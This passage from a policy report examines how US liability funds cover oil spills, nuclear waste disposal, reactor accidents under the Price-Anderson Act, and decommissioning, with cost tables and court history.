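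| What the company can pay | What the fund can pay | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Nothing needed | $0 |
| $20 billion | $1.5 billion | $38.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $53.5 billion |

These figures assume that no other company shares the cost. Restoring the tax would not change them, because the cap determines what the fund can pay. Even if Congress abolished the cap and spent the fund's entire 2024 balance on this spill, the victims of the $5 billion company would still be about $45 billion short.

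A rich company could also leave large damages unpaid if it kept its liability limit. An offshore operator would have to pay for the whole cleanup but could refuse to pay more than about $167.8 million in damages. The fund would cover further damages up to its own cap, and the victims would bear the rest unless Congress acted.

### The oil the tax missed

The fund can pay to clean up "oil of any kind or in any form", as the law defines it. But the tax uses a narrower definition of crude oil, which the IRS concluded in 2011 excludes oil from Canada's oil sands. The sands contain bitumen, a form of petroleum as thick as molasses, which producers process or dilute so that it can flow through a pipeline.

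The exemption comes from a 1980 House committee report on the original Superfund tax. The report said that "crude oil" did not include synthetic petroleum, and gave tar sands, another name for oil sands, as an example. At the time, oil sands supplied only 0.6 percent of Canada's crude production. By 2015 the tax definition had not changed, but the United States was importing 587 million barrels of oil-sands crude a year, about 22 percent of its crude imports.

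If none of the importers paid the tax, the exemption cost the fund about $47 million in 2016, when the tax raised $530 million. The loss may have been smaller, because the IRS said the tax still applied to ordinary petroleum mixed with the bitumen. ExxonMobil also said it had paid the tax on the oil-sands crude that leaked from its pipeline in Mayflower, Arkansas, in 2013.

A single spill could cost the fund much more than a year of lost tax. In 2010 an Enbridge pipeline leaked almost 850,000 gallons of oil-sands crude into a creek that feeds Michigan's Kalamazoo River. Enbridge later put its costs at about $1.2 billion, and the onshore liability limit was then $350 million. If Enbridge had kept the right to limit its liability, it could have asked the fund to reimburse about $850 million, even though much of the spilled oil may never have been taxed.

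The same 1980 report also listed shale oil as synthetic. Oil extracted from shale and similar rock by hydraulic fracturing made up more than half of US crude production by the end of 2015, so taking the words "shale oil" literally could have left a much bigger gap in the tax. But in 2014 the IRS ruled that this kind of oil from the Bakken formation was taxable, because refineries could use it as soon as it came out of the ground.

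Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to tax oil-sands crude, including three in the Congress that began in 2025. Although the oil spill tax has lapsed, the exemption still matters because Superfund's petroleum tax uses the same definition of taxable oil. At the 2026 rate of 18 cents a barrel, exempting as much oil-sands crude as the United States imported in 2015 would cost Superfund up to $106 million a year.

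## Why did the nuclear waste fee build up a fund but no repository?

The Nuclear Waste Fund held $51.4 billion in September 2025, more than five times as much as the oil spill fund, but the United States still has nowhere to bury the waste the money is meant for. Nuclear utilities paid into the fund from 1983 until 2014. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking their spent fuel by 1998, but it still has not done so. Work on a repository stopped because Nevada opposed the only site the law allowed and Congress stopped funding the project, even though the Nuclear Waste Fund never ran out of money.

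### The 1982 bargain

Spent fuel is reactor fuel that can no longer economically sustain a chain reaction. It is hot and highly radioactive, so plant operators keep it in pools of water for several years before they can move it to dry casks. When utilities built the existing reactors, they expected the fuel to leave the site for burial or for reprocessing, which separates out uranium and plutonium to make new fuel. Reprocessing never became a commercial business in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) puts the stock of commercial spent fuel at about 99,000 metric tons in May 2026, growing by about 2,200 tons a year. Nearly all of it is still at the plants that produced it.

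The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for burying this waste deep underground and required the companies that produced it to pay for the work. Each company signed a contract with the Department of Energy, agreeing to pay one mill, or a tenth of a cent, for every kilowatt-hour its reactors generated and sold. In return, the department would begin disposing of the company's fuel by 31 January 1998. Companies had little choice about signing, because under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not license a reactor unless its owner had a contract or was negotiating one in good faith. Owners also owed a one-time fee, at an equivalent rate, for fuel they had used before the new charge began.

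Congress wrote the fee rate into the Act. The rate was supposed to recover the cost of disposal, but nobody knew that cost because the Department of Energy had not chosen the sites or even the type of rock. Congress therefore started with a round number and told the energy secretary to check it every year.

The fee was small for customers. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power in a year would have paid $10 if its utility passed on the whole charge. But the fee brought in about $750 million a year. Reactors were producing 2,000 tons of spent fuel a year in 2013, so this came to roughly $375,000 per ton.

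The nuclear waste fee was a flat levy, but the usual objection to such levies is weaker here because utilities were buying a disposal service rather than accident cover, and every reactor produces spent fuel however carefully its owner runs it. The fee was charged on electricity, which was simple to meter. The main imprecision was that reactors that generated more electricity from each ton of fuel paid more to dispose of that ton.

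### A rate that never changed

If the secretary found the fee was raising too little or too much, he had to propose a new rate to Congress. Under the original Act, the change would take effect after 90 days unless either house objected. Any money left over at the end of the programme would go back to the companies that had paid it.

A federal appeals court described these reviews in its June 2012 ruling in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, published by FindLaw. Officials projected the fund's income from fees and investments, subtracted the expected costs year by year, and checked whether any money would remain at the end. In the review for fiscal year 2008, which covered the period to 2129, they estimated the programme's total cost at $97 billion. That total included money already spent and the cost of burying defence waste,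 which utilities did not have to cover. The court calculated that utilities were responsible for only about $66 billion in future costs.

Most of the scenarios in that review left the fund with money in 2129. The secretary still declined to lower the fee because he did not think one year's analysis was enough to justify a change. No secretary ever proposed a different rate. Inflation cut the fee's real value by more than half between 1983 and 2014, but interest on the unspent balance helped make up for this. Delays to the repository also made the fund look healthier, because money that would have paid for construction kept earning interest.

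### Yucca Mountain

The 1982 Act set out a process for choosing two repository sites. In 1987 Congress cut this short and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada had no commercial nuclear power plants, and it is not among the states whose payments are listed in the department's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*. The Act let a host state object but also let Congress overrule it, and Congress approved the site in 2002.

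By then the department had missed its deadline. It announced in 1995 that it could not open a repository before 2010, and by early 2009 it was aiming for 2020. A few months later the new Obama administration said Yucca Mountain was not a workable option. In 2010 the department moved to withdraw the licence application it had filed in 2008. Congress has provided no new money for the project since fiscal year 2010.

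In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to continue the licensing process, using money left over from earlier years. In their safety review, the commission's staff concluded that the repository would meet all applicable standards, but they advised against authorising construction until the government had secured the land and water rights and completed a further environmental study. The commission finished that study in 2016. The first Trump administration asked Congress three times for money to restart licensing, and Congress refused each time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025) shows that the commission spent only $292 on this work in May 2025 and had $209,094 left.

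### Why the court stopped the fee

The government kept collecting the fee after it abandoned Yucca Mountain. Utilities and state regulators sued, arguing that without a disposal plan, nobody could tell whether the fee was too high.

In his 2010 review, the energy secretary made no new estimate of costs. He argued that he had no evidence the fee was wrong and that the old $97 billion estimate for Yucca Mountain was a good enough guide. In 2012 the court rejected both arguments, because the Act required him to look for the evidence himself and he could not base the fee on a site that his own department had rejected. The court gave him six months to do a proper review.

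In January 2013 Energy Secretary Steven Chu again left the fee unchanged, finding that it was raising neither too little nor too much (Chu 2013, *Secretarial Determination of the Adequacy of the Nuclear Waste Fund Fee*). But in the department's analysis, the fund's final balance ranged from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus.

Compound interest helps explain how a range could become so wide, because small differences in the assumed rate grow large over a long period. The fund had about $28 billion at the end of 2012. If it spent nothing for a century, it would grow to about $200 billion at 2 percent a year, or almost $3.7 trillion at 5 percent.

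The court ruled against the government again on 19 November 2013. Judge Laurence Silberman (2013), who wrote both opinions, called the range "absolutely useless" for deciding whether the fee was adequate. The secretary had a legal duty to reach a conclusion on that question, and saying that none was possible did not fulfill it.

The court also found that the department's new waste strategy contradicted the law. The strategy assumed a repository somewhere other than Yucca Mountain, the only site the Act allowed. It also assumed that the host community would have to consent, though the Act let Congress overrule a state's objection, and that the site would open in 2048, though the Act's deadline was 1998. The government complained that it could use neither Yucca Mountain's costs nor those of an imaginary alternative. Silberman replied that the government had created this problem by dropping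 the site without changing the law.

The government's best argument for keeping the fee was that stopping it might shift disposal costs to future electricity customers. The court agreed that it might, but thought any change in the fee carried the same risk. The court considered it unfair to charge utilities for a hypothetical plan when the existing fund might already cover the cost.

The judges ordered the secretary to ask Congress to set the fee at zero until he complied with the Act or Congress passed a different plan. Chu's successor, Ernest Moniz, sent that request in January 2014, and the court later refused to rehear the case, as the National Law Review reported. Collection stopped on 16 May 2014, according to POWER's *DOE Suspends $750M Annual Nuclear Waste Fee*. The ruling left in place the utilities' obligation to pay for disposal, so the fee can return if a new assessment shows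 the fund needs it.

### What is in the fund

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the following accounts, in millions of dollars:

| | 1983 to September 2025 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from utilities | 21,790 | 8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
| Receipts for defence waste | 3,768 | 0 |
| Other appropriations | 36 | 8 |
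| Total income | 62,942 | 1,963 |
| Total spending | 11,513 | 22 |
| Balance, or change in balance | 51,435 | 1,932 |

Interest and other investment income have added far more to the fund than the utilities have. In 2025 this income was about 2.6 times what the fee used to raise in a year, so the fund has kept growing since the fee ended. Utilities would have paid in roughly another $8.5 billion by September 2025, though, if they had continued at the old rate.

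About $7.5 billion of the spending went on Yucca Mountain and other work towards a first repository. Congress now releases about $12 million a year from the fund. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Oversight FY 2026 Congressional Justification* lists the uses of this money, which include managing the investments, administering the contracts and securing the empty Yucca Mountain site. In 2025 the department also spent $7.9 million from general revenue on interim storage, which accounts for most of the rest of that year's $22 million.

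Some owners still owe the one-time fee for their oldest fuel. At the end of 2025 they owed about $2.8 billion, including interest, and 45 percent of that was for plants in Illinois.

Nobody can say whether $51.4 billion is enough. The 2008 review put the utilities' share of future costs at $66 billion, and in 2012 the court estimated that the fund could reach that amount in less than 20 years without new fees. The fund is roughly on course to do that in the early 2030s. But construction costs have risen since 2008, and a different site could cost much more or much less.

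The money is in Treasury securities, so the government has lent it to itself. The fund's income reduces the reported budget deficit, and spending it on a repository would increase the deficit, which is one reason Congress has found it easier to leave the money alone. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists $54.2 billion in fund assets, including debts owed by utilities, and an almost equal liability for advances and deferred revenue. In accounting terms, nearly all of the money is payment for a service the government has yet to provide.

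### Why taxpayers pay as well

Utilities have had to keep storing fuel that the government promised to take in 1998, and they have sued and won damages for the extra cost. The waste fund does not pay these damages, because the Act restricts it to the disposal programme. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, which Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* (2026) describes as a permanent appropriation for court judgments that have no other source of funds.

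Electricity customers paid for nuclear waste disposal through the fee. The disposal never happened, so taxpayers, mostly the same people, now pay for storage as well.

The damages the government pays utilities have grown quickly. It had paid $565 million by July 2009, when Cawley (2009) testified to the House Budget Committee. The department then expected total damages of more than $12 billion if it started accepting waste by 2020. By late 2024 the government had paid $11.1 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024), and the department estimated that it would owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion. The government paid another $1.12 billion in fiscal year 2025, bringing the total to about $12.2 billion.

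Damages already paid and the 2024 estimate of future damages total $49 billion to $56 billion, about as much as the whole waste fund. The damages and the fund pay for different things, so the damages do not reduce the cost of a repository.

The budget rules make it easier to delay a repository than to build one. Congress has to vote before the department can spend the waste fund on a repository, but the Treasury can pay damages for breach of contract without a new vote, and the money does not come out of the department's budget. The breach therefore puts less pressure on officials than a bill of over a billion dollars a year to taxpayers normally would.

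The department has reduced that pressure further for new reactors. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) examines a revised contract that the department began using about 17 years ago. The department need not finish removing a new reactor's fuel until ten years after the reactor's licence, including any extension, expires. For a typical reactor, that would be about 70 years after it opens. If the department misses this deadline, damages are limited to $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and it may owe nothing if Congress's failure to act caused the delay. The changes protect taxpayers from another large bill, but they remove much of the government's incentive to find a site.

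### Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland also charge nuclear companies in advance for waste disposal, but they update the charges regularly. Sweden's government normally sets each reactor owner's fee every three years, using new estimates of the remaining costs, and owners must provide guarantees in case the fund falls short. Finnish officials recalculate how much each owner should have in the state fund, and the owner pays in any shortfall or gets back any excess.

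Finland and Sweden are both well ahead of the United States. Finland's repository, Onkalo, is the most advanced in the world. Posiva, a waste company jointly owned by the country's nuclear companies, received permission to build it in 2015, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and started a trial run without real spent fuel in 2024. Sweden approved a repository at Forsmark in 2022. SKB, the Swedish equivalent of Posiva, began construction in January 2025 and does not expect to bury any fuel until the 2030s.

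The regular fee updates probably do not explain this lead. They protect against a shortage of money, which the American programme never had. When the government abandoned Yucca Mountain, the fund held more than $24 billion, and the most recent full review had found the fee adequate. A more accurate fee would not have ended Nevada's opposition to the repository.

Two other differences matter more. First, Sweden and Finland gave local councils a veto, and both host municipalities agreed. Both municipalities already had nuclear power plants nearby, so residents knew the industry and many depended on it for work. Second, in both countries the companies that pay for disposal also own the organisation that builds the repository. In the United States, utilities paid a government department that needed money from Congress every year, which gave opponents in Washington a way to stop the project.

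Canada's experience also supports the case for consent. Its Nuclear Waste Management Organization narrowed its search to two areas in Ontario, Ignace and South Bruce, and both communities voted in 2024 to go ahead. The organisation chose the Ignace site that November, but Canada still has to build the repository.

A storage project can evidently fail for lack of state consent even when it does not depend on the waste fund. Private companies proposed temporary stores for spent fuel in Texas and New Mexico, so Congress could not block them simply by withholding money from the fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed both, but Texas passed a law against new storage sites and New Mexico sued. The developers reportedly do not plan to proceed against the states' wishes, even though the Supreme Court threw out Texas's challenge to its site's licence in June 2025.

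Political consent therefore seems to explain more of the difference than the fund's design. But the design prolonged the failure by giving Congress control of the money, keeping the damages out of the department's budget and leaving the companies that had paid with no way to build a repository themselves.

### The 2026 invitation to states

The United States is now looking for states willing to be hosts. On 28 January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to propose sites for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste storage and disposal with fuel production, reprocessing, new reactors and data centres. The department received 28 applications from 26 states, according to POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026). In July the department signed non-binding agreements with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee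 and Utah.

The offer gives states a reason to accept waste, whereas Nevada never had one. AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026) reports the department's estimate that the campuses could attract up to $50 billion in private investment and produce as much as $10 billion in state and local taxes. These figures come from the department promoting the campuses, none of which exists yet.

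In December the department chose Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah to begin drafting host agreements. KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) describes a plan for the company Deep Isolation to drill steel-lined boreholes in Oklahoma and slide sealed canisters of waste into them horizontally. Tennessee has told the department that parts of the state may be suitable for a permanent repository.

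State support may not last as long as these projects would take, because later governors and legislators may dislike an agreement that an earlier governor signed. The projects would also affect the towns nearest the sites. Several Oklahoma cities have expressed interest, but that is a much weaker commitment than the local votes in Canada.

Congress would also have to change the law before the campuses could go ahead as planned, because Yucca Mountain is still the only site the department may consider for a repository, even if another state is willing to host one. The department wants private companies and states to provide most of the money, with limited federal support, even though the waste fund has more than $51 billion. A new law could let the department spend the fund on a different site. It could also give the department a plan whose cost it could estimate, and the court required such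 an estimate before utilities would have to start paying the fee again.

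## How do reactor owners share the cost of an accident, and who bears the rest?

Each nuclear plant buys a private insurance policy against accidents, and the owners of all large reactors promise to share costs above what it covers. They pay nothing towards that promise until such an accident happens, whereas the nuclear waste fee raised billions of dollars decades before the government could use the money. The insurance and the owners' payments could together provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide who, if anyone, pays the rest.

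### From federal guarantee to industry pool

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, but insurers could not offer enough cover for a serious accident. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the business unless it limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

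The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Private insurers provided $60 million of cover, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress at first authorised the government's promise for only ten years, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005).

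The Act also made claims simpler. The owner's cover extends to anyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed and supplied the reactor, so victims can claim from the owner alone. Since 1966, victims of a serious release of radiation have not had to prove that anyone was at fault.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with one from the industry. If the damage from an accident exceeded the private insurance, each owner would pay up to $5 million per reactor. The cap stayed at $560 million, so every new reactor reduced what the government might owe. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the owners' promises came to $400 million and private insurance to $160 million. Together these equalled the cap, which effectively ended the federal guarantee for large reactors. But inflation had cut the cap's value to about $1.5 billion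 in 2019 dollars, so the industry took over less than a third of the original protection.

People living near planned reactors in the Carolinas argued that the cap was unconstitutional. In its 1978 *Duke Power* decision, the Supreme Court upheld it as a reasonable way to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The justices also gave weight to Congress's 1975 commitment to act if damages from an accident exceeded the cap.

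In 1988 Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor and required regular adjustments for inflation. The figure was a compromise between compensating victims and limiting the burden on the industry, not an estimate of the damage an accident might cause. Legislators noted that it was about half of what an owner would pay in waste fees over a reactor's life.

Almost all the growth in cover since 1957 has come from these promises. In 2019 dollars, the private insurance available fell slightly, from $518 million in 1960 to $469 million in 2017.

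In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act for ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new types of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Existing reactors would have kept their cover without the extension, so it matters mainly for new ones.

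### Who pays what

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress chooses | Not specified |

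No account holds the retrospective premiums, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes them as a tier of funds that "contains about $15 billion". If an owner cannot pay on time, the NRC may guarantee the premium and recover the money later, for example through a claim on the plant and its revenue. It can also let an owner in financial difficulty pay more slowly, with interest.

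The size of the pool depends on the number of reactors. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. If owners close more, the pool will shrink unless new reactors open or Congress raises the premium.

New reactors may add little to the pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, which the law counts as one reactor. After an accident elsewhere, its owner would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of the $995.6 million owed if each reactor counted separately. Reactors smaller than 100 megawatts do not join the pool. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors might need only $74 million of private insurance. Under the 1957 guarantee, which still applies to reactors this small, the government would cover damage above that amount, up to the old $560 million limit.

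### A $10 billion accident

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. Owners cannot be required to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so they would pay in five annual instalments, the last of them small.

| Payment | Per reactor | All 95 reactors | Running total, with insurance |
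|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | – | – | $0.50 billion |
| Year 1 | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Year 2 | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $5.19 billion |
| Year 3 | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $7.54 billion |
| Year 4 | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $9.89 billion |
| Year 5 | $1.2 million | $0.11 billion | $10.00 billion |

If the yearly limit leaves too little for valid claims, the law requires the NRC to ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners would repay with interest. Victims could then be paid without waiting five years, but only if Congress approved the advance.

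Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of selected owners and concluded that they could afford $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Above that, small companies and companies with several reactors might have trouble paying.

The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same $100 million per reactor as every other owner, so retrospective premiums are flat, like the oil spill tax.

### An accident on the scale of Fukushima

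In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors released radioactive material. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars. That figure seems to include the cost of cleaning up the plant, which Price-Anderson does not cover. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, says damages to the public alone have exceeded $90 billion.

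If a single American reactor did $90 billion of damage to the public, the $16.3 billion limit would leave $73.7 billion uncovered. The limit would be higher for an accident involving three reactors, because each would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service calculates that limit at $47.8 billion, which would leave $42.2 billion of the same damage uncovered.

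Premiums up to the higher limit may be hard to collect. Three rounds of premiums could cost owners about $74 million per reactor a year, well above what Arceneaux and colleagues thought owners could afford. The NRC could reduce the instalments, but victims would then wait longer for compensation or depend on an advance from Congress.

In their licence renewal applications, American plant owners have estimated that the worst accidents would have off-site economic costs of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The pool could cover the lowest figure in full, but would fall about $40.5 billion short of the highest if one reactor were involved.

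The law promises victims "full and prompt compensation" and requires the president to propose a plan if damages are likely to exceed the limit, but provides no money for this. The Congressional Budget Office advised in 2005 that any federal payment would need new legislation, and that Congress could instead charge the nuclear industry more. Until Congress acted, victims would bear the uncovered losses. A court would also have to ration the available money. It could release only 15 percent before approving a distribution plan or finding that further payments would not undermine one.

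### Three Mile Island

No American accident has come close to using the pool. The largest test of the private insurance was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living costs, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, including $29 million in expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

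This is good evidence that the insurers can pay small claims quickly, but not much evidence about whether dozens of competing companies would pay billions of dollars for another company's accident.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and litigation. The NRC responded by requiring owners to insure against damage on their own sites, currently for at least $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, sells this coverage.

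### What is the liability cap worth?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it saves owners from insuring against the worst accidents or risking more of their own money. The nuclear industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the Senate in 2002 that there was no federal subsidy because electricity prices included the cost of Price-Anderson cover. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the subsidy comes from the damage the cover leaves out. An owner benefits every year from not having to insure against that damage, even if no accident happens. The NRC had concluded in 1983 that the cap was a subsidy but did not estimate its size.

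Published estimates differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Estimate | Value per reactor per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 (2001 dollars) | Cost of more insurance, based on premiums at the time |
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33 million (2001 dollars) | Extrapolation from existing premiums |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | One-tenth to one-quarter of Dubin and Rothwell's figures | The same method, with a correction |
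| Energy Information Administration, 1992 | About $30 million (1991 dollars) | Effect of the cap on insurance premiums |

The anti-nuclear group NIRS reports the 1975 estimate in a fact sheet, and the environmental magazine Grist reports the one from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the price of existing insurance to estimate the cost of much larger policies. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

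The method's result depends heavily on the assumed price of extra cover. The owner of a single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. At the same rate, another $73.7 billion of cover would cost about $162 million a year. At a hundredth of that rate, it would cost about $1.6 million a year. Insurance for rare disasters should cost less per dollar of cover than insurance for smaller accidents, but there have been too few accidents to work out how much less.

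The estimates also imply very different accident probabilities. If the only accident that matters is one that leaves $73.7 billion uncovered, then, ignoring inflation, a subsidy of $30 million a year per reactor implies that each reactor has about a 1-in-2,500 chance of such an accident every year. Among 95 reactors, that would be one accident every 26 years on average. A subsidy of $360,000 implies a chance of about 1 in 200,000. The United States has had no such accident since 1957, which counts somewhat against the higher probability but doesn't show whether the lower one is right.

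Heyes later said that neither academic estimate was precise, including his own. Both assume that insurers know the true odds of an accident and charge accordingly, and he thought that nobody knew them. American Nuclear Insurers described its own method as mainly qualitative in *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*. Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the low end equals more than $35 million a year for a typical reactor, which is above both academic estimates. His guess is better read as an expression of doubt than as another estimate.

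The amount the cap saves an owner can also differ from the amount it costs victims. An owner with $5 billion could lose at most $5 billion to a $90 billion claim even without a cap, so it would not willingly buy $90 billion of insurance. Estimates based on the price of full cover therefore measure the owner's saving only if the law would otherwise require that cover. Victims of such an owner may be better off under Price-Anderson, because the pool gives them access to other companies' money. Supporters of the Act similarly argue that victims might recover less, or wait longer, through ordinary lawsuits.

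The cap could still create moral hazard, but Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the question. He noted that even with the cap, an accident would be enormously expensive for the owner because it would damage the plant and the company's reputation.

### Do owners police one another?

Under the pool, the owner of a well-run reactor could owe $158 million because another owner was careless. In theory this gives owners a reason to police one another, which is part of the pool's appeal as a model for AI. But an owner would bear only about 1 percent of the pooled cost for each reactor it owns, so it might prefer to leave the policing to others.

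To address this problem, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. All American nuclear utilities belong to it. INPO sends teams of its own staff and employees from other plants to evaluate each plant, often against stricter standards than the government's, and gives the plant a numerical rating. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write.

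INPO keeps its reports confidential so that members can share embarrassing information without revealing it to the public or their competitors. If a plant does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns of a violation of federal rules that the company has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

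Insurance gives plant owners another reason to act on these evaluations. INPO's members have told it to share its reports with NEIL, which checks them for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. A plant's rating can affect its premiums and coverage, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. James Ellis, who led INPO, named insurance rates as a source of accountability in a presentation published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

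This is evidence for peer monitoring through a mutual insurer, but weaker evidence for the retrospective premiums, because NEIL insures the owners' own property, not harm to the public. Owners have a strong interest in that cover because repairing or replacing a damaged reactor can cost billions of dollars.

Public liability insurers also inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the insurer's engineers assess risks for pricing and recommend ways to prevent losses, in addition to inspections by INPO and the NRC. But premiums have not always closely reflected how safe each plant was. Under a 1972 rating plan, the insurers adjusted every policy's premium by the same proportion to account for the industry's past losses, regardless of which plant had caused them.

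The timing suggests that shared liability was not the main reason for creating INPO. Owners had been liable for retrospective premiums since 1975, but they set up INPO only after Three Mile Island. At that time, another company's accident could cost an owner at most $5 million per reactor, about half a percent of the cleanup bill at Three Mile Island, and that accident never triggered the premiums.

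The shock of Three Mile Island explains INPO's creation better than retrospective premiums do. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the industry incorporated INPO before a presidential commission published its final report on the accident, although the commission's investigation also influenced the decision. Reactor operators around the world formed a similar association after Chernobyl in 1986, without a worldwide pool of retrospective premiums to encourage them.

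Besides creating liability, another serious accident could have led the government to close reactors or impose expensive new rules, and the public to oppose new plants. An earlier NRC report, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, attributes owners' support for INPO to the recognition that one utility's actions affect all the others. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, centres on this shared vulnerability. Rees also argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to intervene if persuasion failed.

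Peer pressure did not work smoothly at first. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. This change probably came before Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million in 1988, so the larger premium probably does not explain it. The increase may have strengthened owners' interest in INPO afterwards, but no study appears to have isolated its effect.

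The blogger Devanney argues that fear of enormous damage claims drives INPO. The law caps those claims, which weakens his argument, though owners might reasonably worry that Congress would charge them more after a disaster. His point that the plant owners, not the liability insurers, control INPO is more convincing.

American reactors have become safer and more reliable over the past few decades. The NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes this partly to INPO, but also to the utilities' safety culture and to the NRC and its focus on the largest risks. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, the presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to work alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

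## Do reactor owners set aside enough to dismantle their plants?

At the end of 2024, trusts for dismantling the 94 operating American reactors held about $84 billion, and the NRC found no shortfalls. Unlike the retrospective premiums for accidents, this money already exists. Whether it is enough depends on how long each reactor runs, what its trust earns and who owns the plant after it closes.

### How the trusts work

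Decommissioning a reactor means taking it out of service and removing enough radioactive material for the NRC to end its licence. Each owner must pay to decommission its own plant. Under the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, the owner must keep this money in a trust that is separate from its assets and outside its control. A utility can build up the trust gradually if regulators let it recover the cost from customers. An owner that sells power at market prices must generally pay in advance or add a guarantee, for example from its parent company. Such an owner also cannot invest the trust in companies that own reactors.

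The NRC sets a minimum for each reactor with a formula based on 1986 dollars. For the largest pressurised water reactors, the more common American type, the minimum is $105 million. For the largest boiling water reactors, whose radioactive steam contaminates more of the plant, it is $135 million. The minimum is somewhat lower for smaller reactors. Each year the owner multiplies this amount by 0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*, where *L*, *E* and *B* measure how much the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have risen. By the end of 2024 the minimum for a large pressurised water reactor in Georgia was $549 million, more than five times the 1986 figure, while consumer prices had not quite tripled.

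The minimum covers only the radioactive parts of the job and leaves out storing spent fuel and demolishing uncontaminated buildings. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports*, acknowledges that the minimum is not the actual cost but says it provides "the bulk of the funds". That may be an overstatement, because owners can submit their own estimates instead, and those for the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California are about $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion, more than twice the formula minimum for any reactor of the same type.

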